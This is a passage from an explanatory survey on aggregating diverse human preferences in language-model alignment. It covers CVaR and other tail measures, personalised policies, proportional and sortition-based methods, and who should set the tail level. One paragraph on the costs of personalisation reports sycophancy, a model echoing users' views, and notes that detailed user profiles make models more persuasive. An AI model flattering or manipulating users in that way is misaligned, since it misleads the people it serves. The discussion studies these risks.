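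Zou and colleagues tested CVaR as a rule for choosing answers, using a model with 14 billion parameters. For each candidate answer, the rule averaged the lowest scores among its rewordings. Compared with best-of-K, CVaR lowered the mean reward from 6.31 to 5.73 and raised the reward on the worst tenth of prompts only from 5.11 to 5.16. DARC-ε scored higher than CVaR on both measures, at 6.18 and 5.51. These results are weak evidence against CVaR in general, because with about nine scores per candidate, the lowest tenth is a single score, so the rule probably picked the candidate whose lowest score was highest. The scores also came from a reward model, not from people.

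MaxMin-RLHF, Group Robust Preference Optimization and DARC do not train a language model, or choose its answers, by the average utility of the worst-served fraction of people. MaxMin-RLHF uses only the lowest group reward, and its groups were simulated. Group Robust Preference Optimization uses real survey data but compares prediction errors instead of rewards. DARC uses real ratings but averages them across people before measuring the tail. Chaudhary et al. and Liu et al. train language models with CVaR, but over prompts or responses rather than people. Hashimoto et al.'s autocomplete experiment comes closer in one respect, because users reported their own satisfaction, but it used a different risk measure and a very simple language model.

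A direct test would have the same people rate candidate answers to many prompts, using a scale with agreed reference points. The developer would average each person's ratings before finding the tail. Reranking would reduce the computation needed, since the developer could compare several values of α without retraining. The developer would have to choose answers to all the prompts jointly, because an answer that disappoints someone on one prompt matters less if other answers make up for it. The same people would then need to rate the selected answers to new prompts, since some would have been in the original tail only because of a few unlucky ratings.

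## One answer for everyone, or different answers for different people

In the running example, a hundred people have to share one answer. Most methods tested on language models likewise train one policy for everyone. But if a model could identify each person's group, it could give A to the group of 70, B to the group of 20 and C to the group of 10, giving them utilities of 9, 6 and 5 respectively.

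| Tail level α | Best shared answer | Its CVaR | CVaR with personal answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 7.20 | 8.00 |
| 0.5 | B | 6.00 | 7.00 |
| 0.3 | B | 5.33 | 5.67 |
| 0.1 | C | 5.00 | 5.00 |

No shared answer beats personal answers at any tail level α, because each person already has the best answer available to them. The developer therefore doesn't have to choose α.

Brodkey and colleagues give a starker example with two equally common types of user and two responses. Each type prefers a different response, which it values at 1, and values the other at 0. If a model gives every user the first response with probability p and the second otherwise, one type gets p on average and the other gets 1 − p, so average utility is ½ for any p. A policy that can choose the response based on each user's type achieves 1.

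### Which decisions people have to share

A simple test for whether a model can give different people different answers is whether changing Ann's answer would affect Bob. It usually wouldn't if Ann wants a recipe or a simpler explanation of a theorem. But a forum that uses a model to remove abusive posts needs one rule for all its members. An agent also affects more than one person when it books dinner for two people or negotiates with a landlord for a tenant. New users with no history all get whatever default the developer chose.

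*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction. When a system has little effect on outsiders, people who disagree can each run their own system, and they lose only the benefits of cooperating. When a system seriously harms others, a failure to agree can lead to conflict or exploitation.

Many requests fall in between. If Ann asks for advice about a quarrel with her neighbour, only she reads the answer, but what she does next affects the neighbour too.

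### Learning what each group prefers

A developer can train a separate policy for each group if the groups don't overlap. But one user may be a parent, a coffee expert and over 50, and still can get only one answer. Training a policy for every combination of K groups could require 2ᴷ policies, and most of them would have very little data.

Brodkey and colleagues' method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), avoids this. For a given prompt, it keeps a set of probabilities over the candidate answers for each group, along with a weight for the group. Each round of training has three steps:

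1. A new user arrives, and the algorithm blends the probabilities of all the groups that the user belongs to, using their weights.
2. The user compares two answers, one drawn from this blend and the other chosen at random from the rest.
3. Each of the user's groups shifts its probabilities towards the winner. It also gains weight if its own probabilities did better than the blend.

The finished policy averages the blends from every round. Each user needs to provide only one comparison, which is used in training for every group they belong to. The number of users required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share. Protecting a group that makes up 5% of users therefore requires about four times as many users as protecting one that makes up 20%.

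GLHF limits each group's distortion, which here is the average utility the group would get from its own best fixed probabilities, divided by the average utility it gets. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, and the limit on drift allows the model to give that answer, the group's distortion approaches 1 as data accumulate.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They used the ratings to simulate one comparison per person, then measured utility with held-out ratings. The six groups overlapped and included everyone, parents and people who work from home. In a second test, a language model rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 personas. The table shows the average distortion for the worst-served group.

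| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Choosing at random | 1.12 | 1.74 |

With GLHF, the worst-served group would have gotten about 8% more utility from its best fixed probabilities. With Nash learning, the figure was 28%. Choosing a coffee at random served the worst-off group better than either method that learned one policy for everyone. Those methods raised the population's average utility but lowered the utility of several groups.

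The coffee ratings come from real people, which is better evidence than most tests in this field offer. But the team chose the groups partly by judgement after looking at some of the data, and one person's coffee doesn't affect anyone else. GLHF also needs each user's group memberships as input for every answer.

Users can also get different answers by choosing different products. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) model a market in which every AI provider has its own agenda, such as a drug company whose model favours its own products. They assume that a weighted mix of what the providers want from each user comes close to that user's own interests. If providers can tailor their models to each user, competition benefits every user nearly as much as a perfectly aligned model that knew only what all the providers know. If each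 provider must offer all users the same model, the market can settle on models that tell users nothing useful, since a provider may withhold information that would help one user because it dislikes what another would do with it.

### What personal answers cost

Personalisation works better for some people than for others. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), the model matched values centred on other people's welfare more easily than values centred on personal success. Training helped both kinds of user, but those whose values are harder to match may still get worse service.

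Personalization also reduces privacy, since users whose needs differ most from the default have to reveal those needs to get better answers. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* says that value profiles should be used only with informed consent that users can withdraw. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) warns that a model with a familiar personality may encourage people to share too much, and that detailed information about a user makes a model more persuasive.

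A model that adapts to a user's opinions may also reinforce them. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes sycophancy, the tendency to echo a user's views, as the best-documented problem with personalisation. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) suggests that each user could end up in an echo chamber. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalisation but accepts that people could lose the common facts they need for public debate. It recommends limits on personalisation that guarantee some diversity of views.

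There is less evidence about how large these effects are. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 992 people discussed relationships with a language model every day for five days. The model had access to earlier conversations for some participants, to survey answers for others, and to no personal information for the rest. Repeated use did more than personalisation to change how close people felt to the model and how useful they found it, but personalisation did affect how people shared information and sought advice. Because the trial was short and covered only relationships, it can't show whether personalised models divide a society over politics.

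Effects on third parties are the hardest problem to solve through more personalisation. A model that gives every parent the advice they like best may serve their children badly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a good assistant promotes its user's interests only within limits that protect other people. It might try to dissuade an angry user from taking revenge, and refuse a direct request to cause harm. Those limits have to be the same for everyone, so people who disagree about them still need a way to decide on them together.

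### Giving each view its share

When a model can't tell users apart, it can still vary its answers so that each view gets a share. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, start with two responses that split a population 51 to 49. Without a penalty for drift, both RLHF and Nash learning always give the slightly more popular response. If two people in a hundred change their minds, the model switches entirely to the other response.

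Kim and colleagues want each response to appear about as often as people rank it first. Comparisons don't reveal that share exactly, but they do set an upper limit. Anyone whose favourite is A will choose it over every alternative, so A's share of first choices can't exceed its lowest win rate. The method gives each response a probability proportional to this limit:

probability of response i = uᵢ / (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_M), where uᵢ is response i's lowest win rate against any alternative.

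In the running example, suppose the group of 10 slightly prefers C to A. A's lowest win rate is then 70%, against C. B's lowest is 20%, against A, and C's lowest is 10%, against B. These add up to 100%, so the model gives A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%. The table compares the resulting average utilities with those from always giving B or always giving C.

| Policy | The 70 | The 20 | The 10 | Mean | CVaR at α = 0.3 |
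|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 8.2 | 3.1 | 4.8 | 6.84 | 3.67 |
| Always B | 7 | 6 | 4 | 6.50 | 5.33 |
| Always C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The group of 20 gets its favourite answer 20% of the time, but 70% of the time it gets A, which it values at only 2. Always giving B would nearly double the group's average utility. The proportional rule counts only first choices, so the probabilities would be the same even if the group valued A at −100.

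Unlike CVaR, a proportional share doesn't require a common scale of utility, and it limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. A group that makes up a share w of the population can't push its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2, or 55% for a group of 10%. That bound is loose, but Kim and colleagues found much smaller gains in practice. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, misreporting by one group raised its favourite's probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and by less than 0.1 points under a version of their method.

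Proportionality also conflicts with the principle that a response which beats every other in majority contests should always win. In the film test, RLHF's choices beat a randomly selected film in 78% of comparisons, compared with 60% for the fully proportional policy's choices. But the proportional policy recommended every film at least 49% as often as people ranked it first, while RLHF never recommended some films that people had ranked first. The same trade-off appeared in a test on a small language model with simulated opinions about colours, but it was less clear with longer answers about general topics.

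### Choosing who is counted

Developers can instead change whose preferences they train on. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, borrow sortition, the selection of people by lot, from citizens' assemblies. They used a lottery to draw panels of 145 from 1,394 raters in PRISM, a public dataset that records raters' demographic traits. The panels roughly matched the US adult population on seven traits, including age, religion and education. The lottery maximized the lowest individual chance of selection, so that raters from scarce groups weren't left out.

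One version, Hard Panel, trains only on the ratings of a single panel. Soft Panel keeps everyone's ratings and weights each person by their chance of being selected for the panel. The team trained Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters on each version. A language model wrote 3,000 test questions based on 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on, and GPT-5.2 ranked the answers. The largest Hard Panel model beat a model that weighted all raters equally in 61.8% of comparisons, and the Soft Panel model did so in 52.0%.

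Hard Panel's lead over Soft Panel is puzzling. Sana and colleagues prove that Soft Panel's training objective equals the average of Hard Panel's over all the panels the lottery could draw, so if better representation explained the gain, the two should do about equally well. Some of the lead may come from the particular 145 people selected, only 56 of whom were based in the United States. A later version of the paper, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, adds a second dataset and concludes that the benefit depends on the data.

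Sortition addresses a different problem from CVaR. In the running example, a perfectly representative panel of ten would have seven members from the largest group, two from the second-largest and one from the smallest. Averaging their utilities would still select A, which gives the two members of the second-largest group a utility of 2. But CVaR also needs a representative sample.

### Juries that change over time

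A panel's values may become outdated while the model remains in use. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes a jury of reward models, each representing one person. Every juror's model is a weighted mix of a few shared reward functions, so adding a juror means learning only that juror's weights, which took 20 comparisons in Freedman's tests. For each question, the language model writes several candidate answers, each juror ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Freedman mainly uses instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices. Language models often produce near-copies of an answer, and instant runoff keeps these from splitting its vote.

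Freedman tested the system with simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, who voted on answers about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. Four voting rules produced the same most frequent winner in seven of nine cases when all jurors came from one century, but in only one of three when the jury combined centuries. The choice of rule therefore seems to matter most when people disagree deeply. Freedman wrote each century's moral profiles by hand, so the test illustrates how the system works but doesn't show how real people's values have changed.

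To keep the jury current, developers would recruit new jurors in each period and drop those recruited more than a set number of periods ago. Freedman proves that the distance between the jury's values and the population's is at most

estimation error + sampling error + (ω − 1)δ/2,

where ω is the number of periods that jurors serve and δ is the most that the population's values shift in one period. Longer service allows a larger jury, which reduces sampling error, but leaves more jurors with outdated views. If jurors serve for five periods, the last term is 2δ.

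Because the jurors submit only rankings, a developer could replace the voting rule with CVaR only by putting their scores on a common scale.

### Norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a more basic objection to all these methods. They argue that preferences are evidence about what people value, and that satisfying as many preferences as possible is the wrong goal. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a model that can reproduce copyrighted stories. Adding up their answers may measure their enjoyment correctly, but it ignores the copyright holders' claims. Giving the copyright holders a veto could be fairer, even though they are a small minority.

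Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a contractualist alternative, in which AI systems follow standards that the affected people could agree on. These standards would depend on a system's role, so a self-driving car would follow the rules of the road and an assistant would follow norms for good assistance. People who rank outcomes very differently may still accept the same rules. Kazeev and Phan similarly hope that people with different values can accept a minimum set of shared norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that no developer has an incentive to build an AI that impartially serves all of humanity, and that such a system would concentrate too much power. This argument is weaker when a company is choosing how its chatbot should answer one contested question.

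Contractualism still requires comparing people's interests. In one version that the paper discusses, a standard must be something nobody could reasonably reject, and judging this requires some idea of how much each person stands to lose. If the size of the loss decides whose objection is stronger, contractualism gives the same result as minimax regret, which picks B in the running example. A contractualist may also consider rights and responsibilities, which a utility score leaves out.

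Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept cautious aggregation as a practical tool. They suggest that when people disagree about whether a response is harmful, a developer might give more weight to the people it affects most, or even all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. They argue that the developer must justify such a rule by its results, since no formula is a complete account of what is right.

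### Whether caution makes answers bland

A common complaint is that protecting the least satisfied rewards answers that nobody hates and nobody finds useful. In the running example, C fits that description, and CVaR picks it when α is below 0.2. But C wins only because the worst-served people value it at 5. If it were so vague that everyone valued it at 3, B would beat it at every tail level, because B's lowest utility is 4. A useless answer is more likely to win when raters judge only whether answers are offensive, because it can then score highly.

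Ordinary training already produces generic answers. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 language models questions that have many equally good answers. When asked simply to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. The most conformist models were heavily trained assistants from major companies, while lightly trained models and those trained to play a character gave more varied answers. Models can therefore give bland answers without a tail objective, though these results can't show whether adding one would make the answers blander.

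There is better evidence for the complaint when a group has to agree on a single text. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform where AI agents deliberate for their users. It compares ten ways of writing one consensus statement, using two language models as judges across ten deliberations. No method was best both at representing the participants' views and at giving policymakers something definite to act on. The agents themselves caused some of the sameness. Their opinions were more alike when they wrote from general notes about their users than when they had interviewed those users on the topic, and in one deliberation 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase.

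*Generative Social Choice* (2025) avoids a single vague text by writing a statement for each group of people with similar views. Its instructions call for one clear stance and plenty of detail in each statement. Separate statements work for a report on public opinion but not for a rule that everyone has to follow.

Even a shared answer needn't be the safest one available. *Hidden Consensus* collected judgements of three responses to each of 107 prompts based on Malaysian online discussions. Choosing one winner for each prompt often discarded other responses that at least two thirds of annotators also accepted. When several responses are widely accepted, a developer can set a minimum for the worst-served people and pick the most useful answer that meets it. In the running example, requiring a CVaR of at least 4 at α = 0.1 rules out A. B and C qualify, and the developer picks B because it has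 the higher average.

### When a risk measure is still needed

A population risk measure is easiest to justify when people have to share a decision, such as a moderation rule, a default setting or the limits on what an assistant may do to outsiders. It also helps when a developer can't identify users or shouldn't try to. In the example with two types of user, CVaR applied to each person's average utility favours choosing between the responses at random, as it favours tossing a coin for a single dose of medicine.

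Risk measures are also useful for personalised systems, because the formula works whether or not everyone gets the same answer. Suppose a model is meant to give each group in the running example its best answer, but it misclassifies ten people in the group of 20 as members of the largest group and gives them A. The average falls from 8.0 to 7.6, which is still higher than any shared answer achieves. But CVaR at α = 0.1 falls from 5 to 2, whereas those ten people would have had 5 if the model had given everyone C.

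## Who sets the tail level, and at what scale it applies

When people have to share a decision, α determines who has to accept a worse outcome. In the running example, lowering α from 0.7 to 0.6 changes the choice from A to B. Each person in the group of seventy then loses 2 units, each in the group of ten loses 1, and each in the group of twenty gains 4. More data on people's satisfaction can't show whether this exchange is fair, so setting α is a value judgement, as is using the plain average.

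In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) warn that settings like the tail level concentrate power in whoever chooses them. They add that ordinary RLHF already involves such a choice, because the developer decides whose judgements to collect. They leave open who should decide.

A developer could choose α without outside input, perhaps following Buchak's principle of adopting the most cautious reasonable attitude. The developer could also ask the public, or train several models and let someone else pick one.

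If the public chooses α, it matters whether people vote before or after they know which group they belong to. Suppose the hundred people already know. The seventy vote for an α above 0.65, win, and get A, which leaves the twenty at 2. A direct vote on the answers would have the same result. The most useful evidence therefore comes from experiments in which people chose a rule before they knew their own position.

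### Choosing a rule for an AI assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, ran five online studies with 2,508 people. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a bonus, on fields that ranged from sparse to dense. The other three players were bots, although participants in most of the studies thought they were people. An AI assistant would add to the group's harvest, and the participant chose whether its principle would be to help the most disadvantaged players or to collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the best fields. Some participants chose before learning which field was theirs, and others chose afterwards.

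In four of the five studies, people who didn't know their field were more likely than those who did to choose help for the worst-off. Their odds were 9.3 times as high in the first study, which was small and had a wide margin of error, and 2.6 and 2.2 times as high in the two largest.

Participants then received a new field and said whether they would choose the same principle again. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst-off would now benefit from switching principles. Among them, 66% of those who first chose without knowing their field kept their principle, compared with 30% of those who knew it.

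Among participants in the first study who didn't know their field, mentioning fairness when explaining their choices accounted for 51% of the variation in those choices, and attitude to risk for 6.5%. This suggests that a survey of people's risk attitudes would be a poor way to find the α they favour. The evidence that fairness motivated them is weaker than it looks from these figures, because participants explained their choices only after making them. In the study that told participants the other players were bots, who have no claim to fair treatment, not knowing their field still made people favour the worst-off.

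In the fifth study, the team replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only charts of the results. The effect was no longer statistically significant. A developer who surveys the public about α would therefore need to explain the options in words, and the wording could influence the answers.

These results support giving the worse-off extra weight, but they don't favour any particular rule. With only two options, supporters of maximin, a guaranteed minimum or CVaR at a low α would all make the same choice. In the study where participants moved around a virtual field, the assistant that favoured the disadvantaged mainly helped two of the four players, which is closer to CVaR at α = 0.5 than to maximin. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing rules that combine a guaranteed minimum with a high total.

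### A guaranteed minimum

An earlier set of experiments did offer such a rule. In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) brought together groups of five students in the United States, Canada and Poland. The students studied four principles for distributing income: maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, maximise the average above a guaranteed floor, or maximise the average while limiting the gap between richest and poorest. They passed a test on the principles, practised applying them for small payments, and then discussed as a group which one to adopt. In most of the experiments they had to agree unanimously, and each student received a random income class only afterwards.

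The table shows one of the practice problems. The chances come from *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026), which repeats the experiment with AI agents. The last two rows are calculated from the figures above them.

| Chance of each class | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 | Distribution 3 | Distribution 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $32,000 | $28,000 | $31,000 | $21,000 |
| 10% | $27,000 | $22,000 | $24,000 | $20,000 |
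| 50% | $24,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 | $19,000 |
| 25% | $13,000 | $17,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| 10% | $12,000 | $13,000 | $14,000 | $15,000 |
| Average | $20,750 | $19,150 | $19,850 | $18,050 |
| CVaR picks it when α is | above 0.67 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.67 | below 0.3 |

Of the 81 groups that reached a decision, only one chose to maximise the lowest income (maximin), ten chose to maximise average income, and about three in four chose to maximise average income while keeping the lowest income above a floor. The floors averaged about $11,000 in North America and $19,700 in Poland. Students' backgrounds explained only about 3% of the variation in their initial support for the floor principle. An experiment by Michelbach and colleagues found more variation between people. Sex and race helped predict how participants weighed competing principles, and a considerable minority followed maximin.

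Frohlich and Oppenheimer's results are evidence against both maximin and the plain average as the public's choice. They provide less evidence about CVaR, which was not among the four principles. In the practice problem, a floor of $13,000 or $14,000 selects distribution 3, and so does CVaR with α between 0.5 and 0.67.

The students' reasons fit a floor better than CVaR. One wanted everyone to have the basic things and added, "After that I don't really care." A floor gives the worst-served people no extra weight once they have reached it, while CVaR gives them the same extra weight however well off they are.

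The results may not carry over to AI systems. Many groups worried that generous support would discourage work, which is not a concern when a chatbot chooses between answers. They were also distributing money, and an extra dollar usually matters less to richer people, so a preference for an income floor doesn't show how people would weigh gains and losses in utility.

A floor also replaces one disputed number with another. In the running example, A has the highest average among the answers that leave nobody below 2. With a floor of 4 the choice is B, and with a floor of 5 it is C. No answer meets a floor of 6.

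Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated how welfare floors would affect 2,387 people who had compared language-model responses. They estimated each person's preferences and measured welfare relative to a model that chooses between responses at random. Maximising the average left some people worse off than random choice would. A floor prevented this but lowered the average, and the loss came from protecting a small number of people. Mathematically, the floor has the same effect as giving extra weight to those who would otherwise fall below it. The welfare figures come from a simple model of preferences, so they don't measure how satisfied people would actually have been.

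### Finding someone's α with a few questions

Once a developer has decided whom to ask, a short series of choices can reveal which α a person favours. Suppose option X gives everyone a utility of 5, while option Y gives a quarter of people 1 and the rest 9. For α above 0.25, the CVaR of Y is 9 − 2/α, which equals 5 when α is 0.5. Someone who follows CVaR will choose Y if their α is above 0.5 and X if it is below. If they choose X, the next question can cut the share of people who get 1 under Y to an eighth, which tests whether their α is above 0.25. Each answer halves the remaining range, so seven questions locate α to within 0.01.

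Becquey and colleagues use this kind of search to find the power p in the power-mean family. They prove that the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the precision required, so halving the permitted error adds about one question. In their tests, the search took about ten questions on average and never more than 25.

Becquey and colleagues tested four language models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 4, on dilemmas such as how to distribute disaster relief. The result depended on where the search began. When it started from the average, all four models appeared to favour something close to the average. When it started from the worst-case rule, they tended to appear more egalitarian. The team suggests that the models may have been adopting whatever position the first questions implied, and that including some random dilemmas might reduce the effect. A developer therefore can't settle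 α by asking a model. The starting point might also influence people, but the team didn't test them.

The method also assumes that the person follows a rule from the chosen family. Someone who wants the highest average with nobody below 2 will reject Y however few people it leaves at 1, so the search will return an α close to 0. If Y leaves the badly served people at 3, the same person will always choose the higher average, and the search will return an α of 1. Most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups wanted a floor, so a developer should check for one by repeating the questions at different levels of utility.

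### A short menu of models

Many people find it easier to judge the consequences of a policy than to choose a number. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, show how to reduce a family of rules to a small set of policies, called a portfolio. For every power p from maximin to the average, at least one policy in the portfolio must achieve a required share ρ of the best possible score.

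Their algorithm starts with a p low enough that its best policy also meets the requirement for maximin. It then finds how far p can rise while that policy still meets the requirement, adds the best policy for the new p, and repeats these steps until it reaches the average. The number of policies is at most proportional to

ln κ / ln(1/ρ),

where κ is the highest possible reward divided by the lowest. This limit doesn't depend on how many people or groups the policy affects.

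The team tested the method on two simulations and on data from a health programme in India, where staff decide which mothers to telephone. On the health data, a single policy achieved at least 92% of the best score across the range of p, and two policies achieved 98%. Seven random policies achieved 67%. No portfolio needed more than ten policies. None of the tests involved a language model.

The same idea works for CVaR. In the running example, B alone achieves at least 80% of the best score at every α, and B and C together achieve at least 90%. These percentages depend on where zero is on the utility scale. If the developer added 10 to every utility, B alone would achieve at least 93%, even though nobody's satisfaction would change.

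Someone has to choose the tail level, α. Each user can choose their own when the tail contains possible responses to that user, as in Liu and colleagues' model, which takes α as an input. But if the tail contains people, one user's choice of α affects how the model treats everyone else.

### Each prompt or all prompts

A developer who has chosen α must also decide whether to measure the tail on each prompt or across everything the system does. In the MaxMin-RLHF example with two kinds of request, one policy gave both groups 3 every time, and the other gave each group 8 on one kind and 0 on the other. With equal-sized groups and α = 0.5, applying CVaR to each prompt selects the first policy, while applying it to each group's average across prompts selects the second. Protecting the worst-served group on every prompt therefore lowers both groups' average from 4 to 3.

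Measuring across prompts can also compensate a group for low utility on one prompt with higher utility on another. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and the first always gives group 1 a utility of 0 and group 2 a utility of 10. On the second prompt, the model can give both groups 6, or give group 1 a utility of 8 and group 2 a utility of 2. Maximizing CVaR on each prompt selects the equal answer, which leaves group 1 with an average of 3. Maximizing CVaR over the groups' averages across prompts selects the unequal answer, which raises group 1's average to 4 and leaves group 2 with 6.

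Kim, Moondra and colleagues describe the usual advice for systems that act repeatedly. A developer should score each run separately if the result of a single run matters most, and score average results if the policy will run many times and its rewards accumulate.

Averaging relies on a forecast of what people will ask. If nine in ten requests in the MaxMin-RLHF example turned out to be of one kind, the group not favoured on those requests would get an average of 0.8 from the policy that favours one group at a time, compared with 3 from the equal policy.

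Deciding each prompt separately can also make a system harder to manipulate. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences if people vote on each prompt and more votes for an answer never make it less likely. One such rule picks a person at random for each prompt and follows that person's choice. In the MaxMin-RLHF example, it gives each group an average of 3.5, between the two policies. The guarantee against misreporting doesn't extend to CVaR on each prompt, because CVaR depends on how strongly people say they feel.

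### Plans that change partway through

In long interactions, a developer who recalculates the tail along the way can reverse the original plan. Suppose a hundred people use an assistant to find housing. Fifty find a home quickly and score 10 whatever the assistant does next. For the other fifty, the assistant can spread its effort evenly or concentrate it on half of them.

| Plan for the remaining fifty | Their utilities | CVaR over all hundred, α = 0.5 | CVaR over the fifty, α = 0.5 |
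|---|---|---|---|
| Spread the effort | 3 each | 3 | 3 |
| Concentrate it | 8 for twenty-five, 0 for twenty-five | 4 | 0 |

At the start, the tail contains all fifty people who still need a home. CVaR weights them equally, so it favours concentrating the effort, which has the higher average. Once the others have left, the tail contains only the worst-served twenty-five of those who remain, and CVaR favours spreading the effort, even though no one's preferences have changed and nothing unexpected has happened.

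This reversal also comes from CVaR's sensitivity to people whom a choice doesn't affect, so the plain average and the entropic value avoid it. The same reversal can happen with probabilities instead of people, if we replace the fifty who find homes with a 50% chance that everything goes well.

A developer could keep to the original plan by adjusting α as people leave. All fifty remaining people were in the original tail, so the assistant would use α = 1 for them. The developer would need a record of who was in the original tail, and would have to defend a plan that leaves twenty-five people with nothing.

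The developer could instead apply CVaR at every step to the CVaR of the steps that follow. This removes the reversals, but the caution accumulates with each step. If each of ten steps has two equally likely results and α is always 0.5, the final score can depend entirely on one unlucky sequence that has a 1 in 1,024 chance of occurring.

### Authority and disclosure

These settings affect who gains and who loses, so the people affected can ask what gives a developer the right to choose them. *Value pluralism and AI value alignment* analyses such choices with the COMAL framework (criteria, origin, measurement, aggregation and legitimacy). It argues that many alignment projects presented as pluralistic or collective can still fall short of democratic legitimacy. On this view, collecting ratings from a diverse group doesn't justify the rule used to combine them.

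*Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) separates decisions about values from decisions about who may make them and by what process. Setting the level of a tail measure at α = 0.3 is a decision about values, while letting the company's engineers set it is a decision about authority. In a talk the same year, *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, Kasirzadeh said that developers usually leave their assumptions about authority implicit and give little reason for preferring one approach over another.

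Public involvement could help in setting the tail level. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, argues that voting and discussion can show that people have endorsed a principle, in addition to any arguments in its favour. This matters most for systems that operate nationally or internationally. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, set out milestones for making decisions about AI more democratic. They count Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI as first steps.

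Choosing α by vote can conflict with the purpose of a tail measure. If a majority votes for α = 1, the minority loses the protection that CVaR was meant to provide. Someone who regards that protection as a right will want to set a limit on α before the vote, and must then explain who has the authority to set it.

Whoever decides, others need enough information to challenge the result. Kasirzadeh proposes "value cards" that record the choices behind a system. Wu and Bodhwani likewise hold that a claim of pluralism must state what the model is meant to do and whose preferences define success. For a model trained with CVaR, such a card would need to include:

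- which people the measure covers, and how the developer recruited the raters who represent them;
- how the developer measured satisfaction, and what the zero on the scale means;
- whether the tail contains individuals, groups, prompts or responses;
- the value of α, any weight on the plain average, and the range of α that would have led to the same model;
- whether the developer measured the tail on each prompt or across all of them, over what period and with what mix of requests;
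- who chose these settings, by what process, and how other people can contest them.

In the running example, a card listing only "B, α = 0.6" would hide how close the decision was. If the card also included the range, the seventy people who would prefer A could see that any α above 0.65 would have led to A, and the twenty could see how easily they might have lost B.
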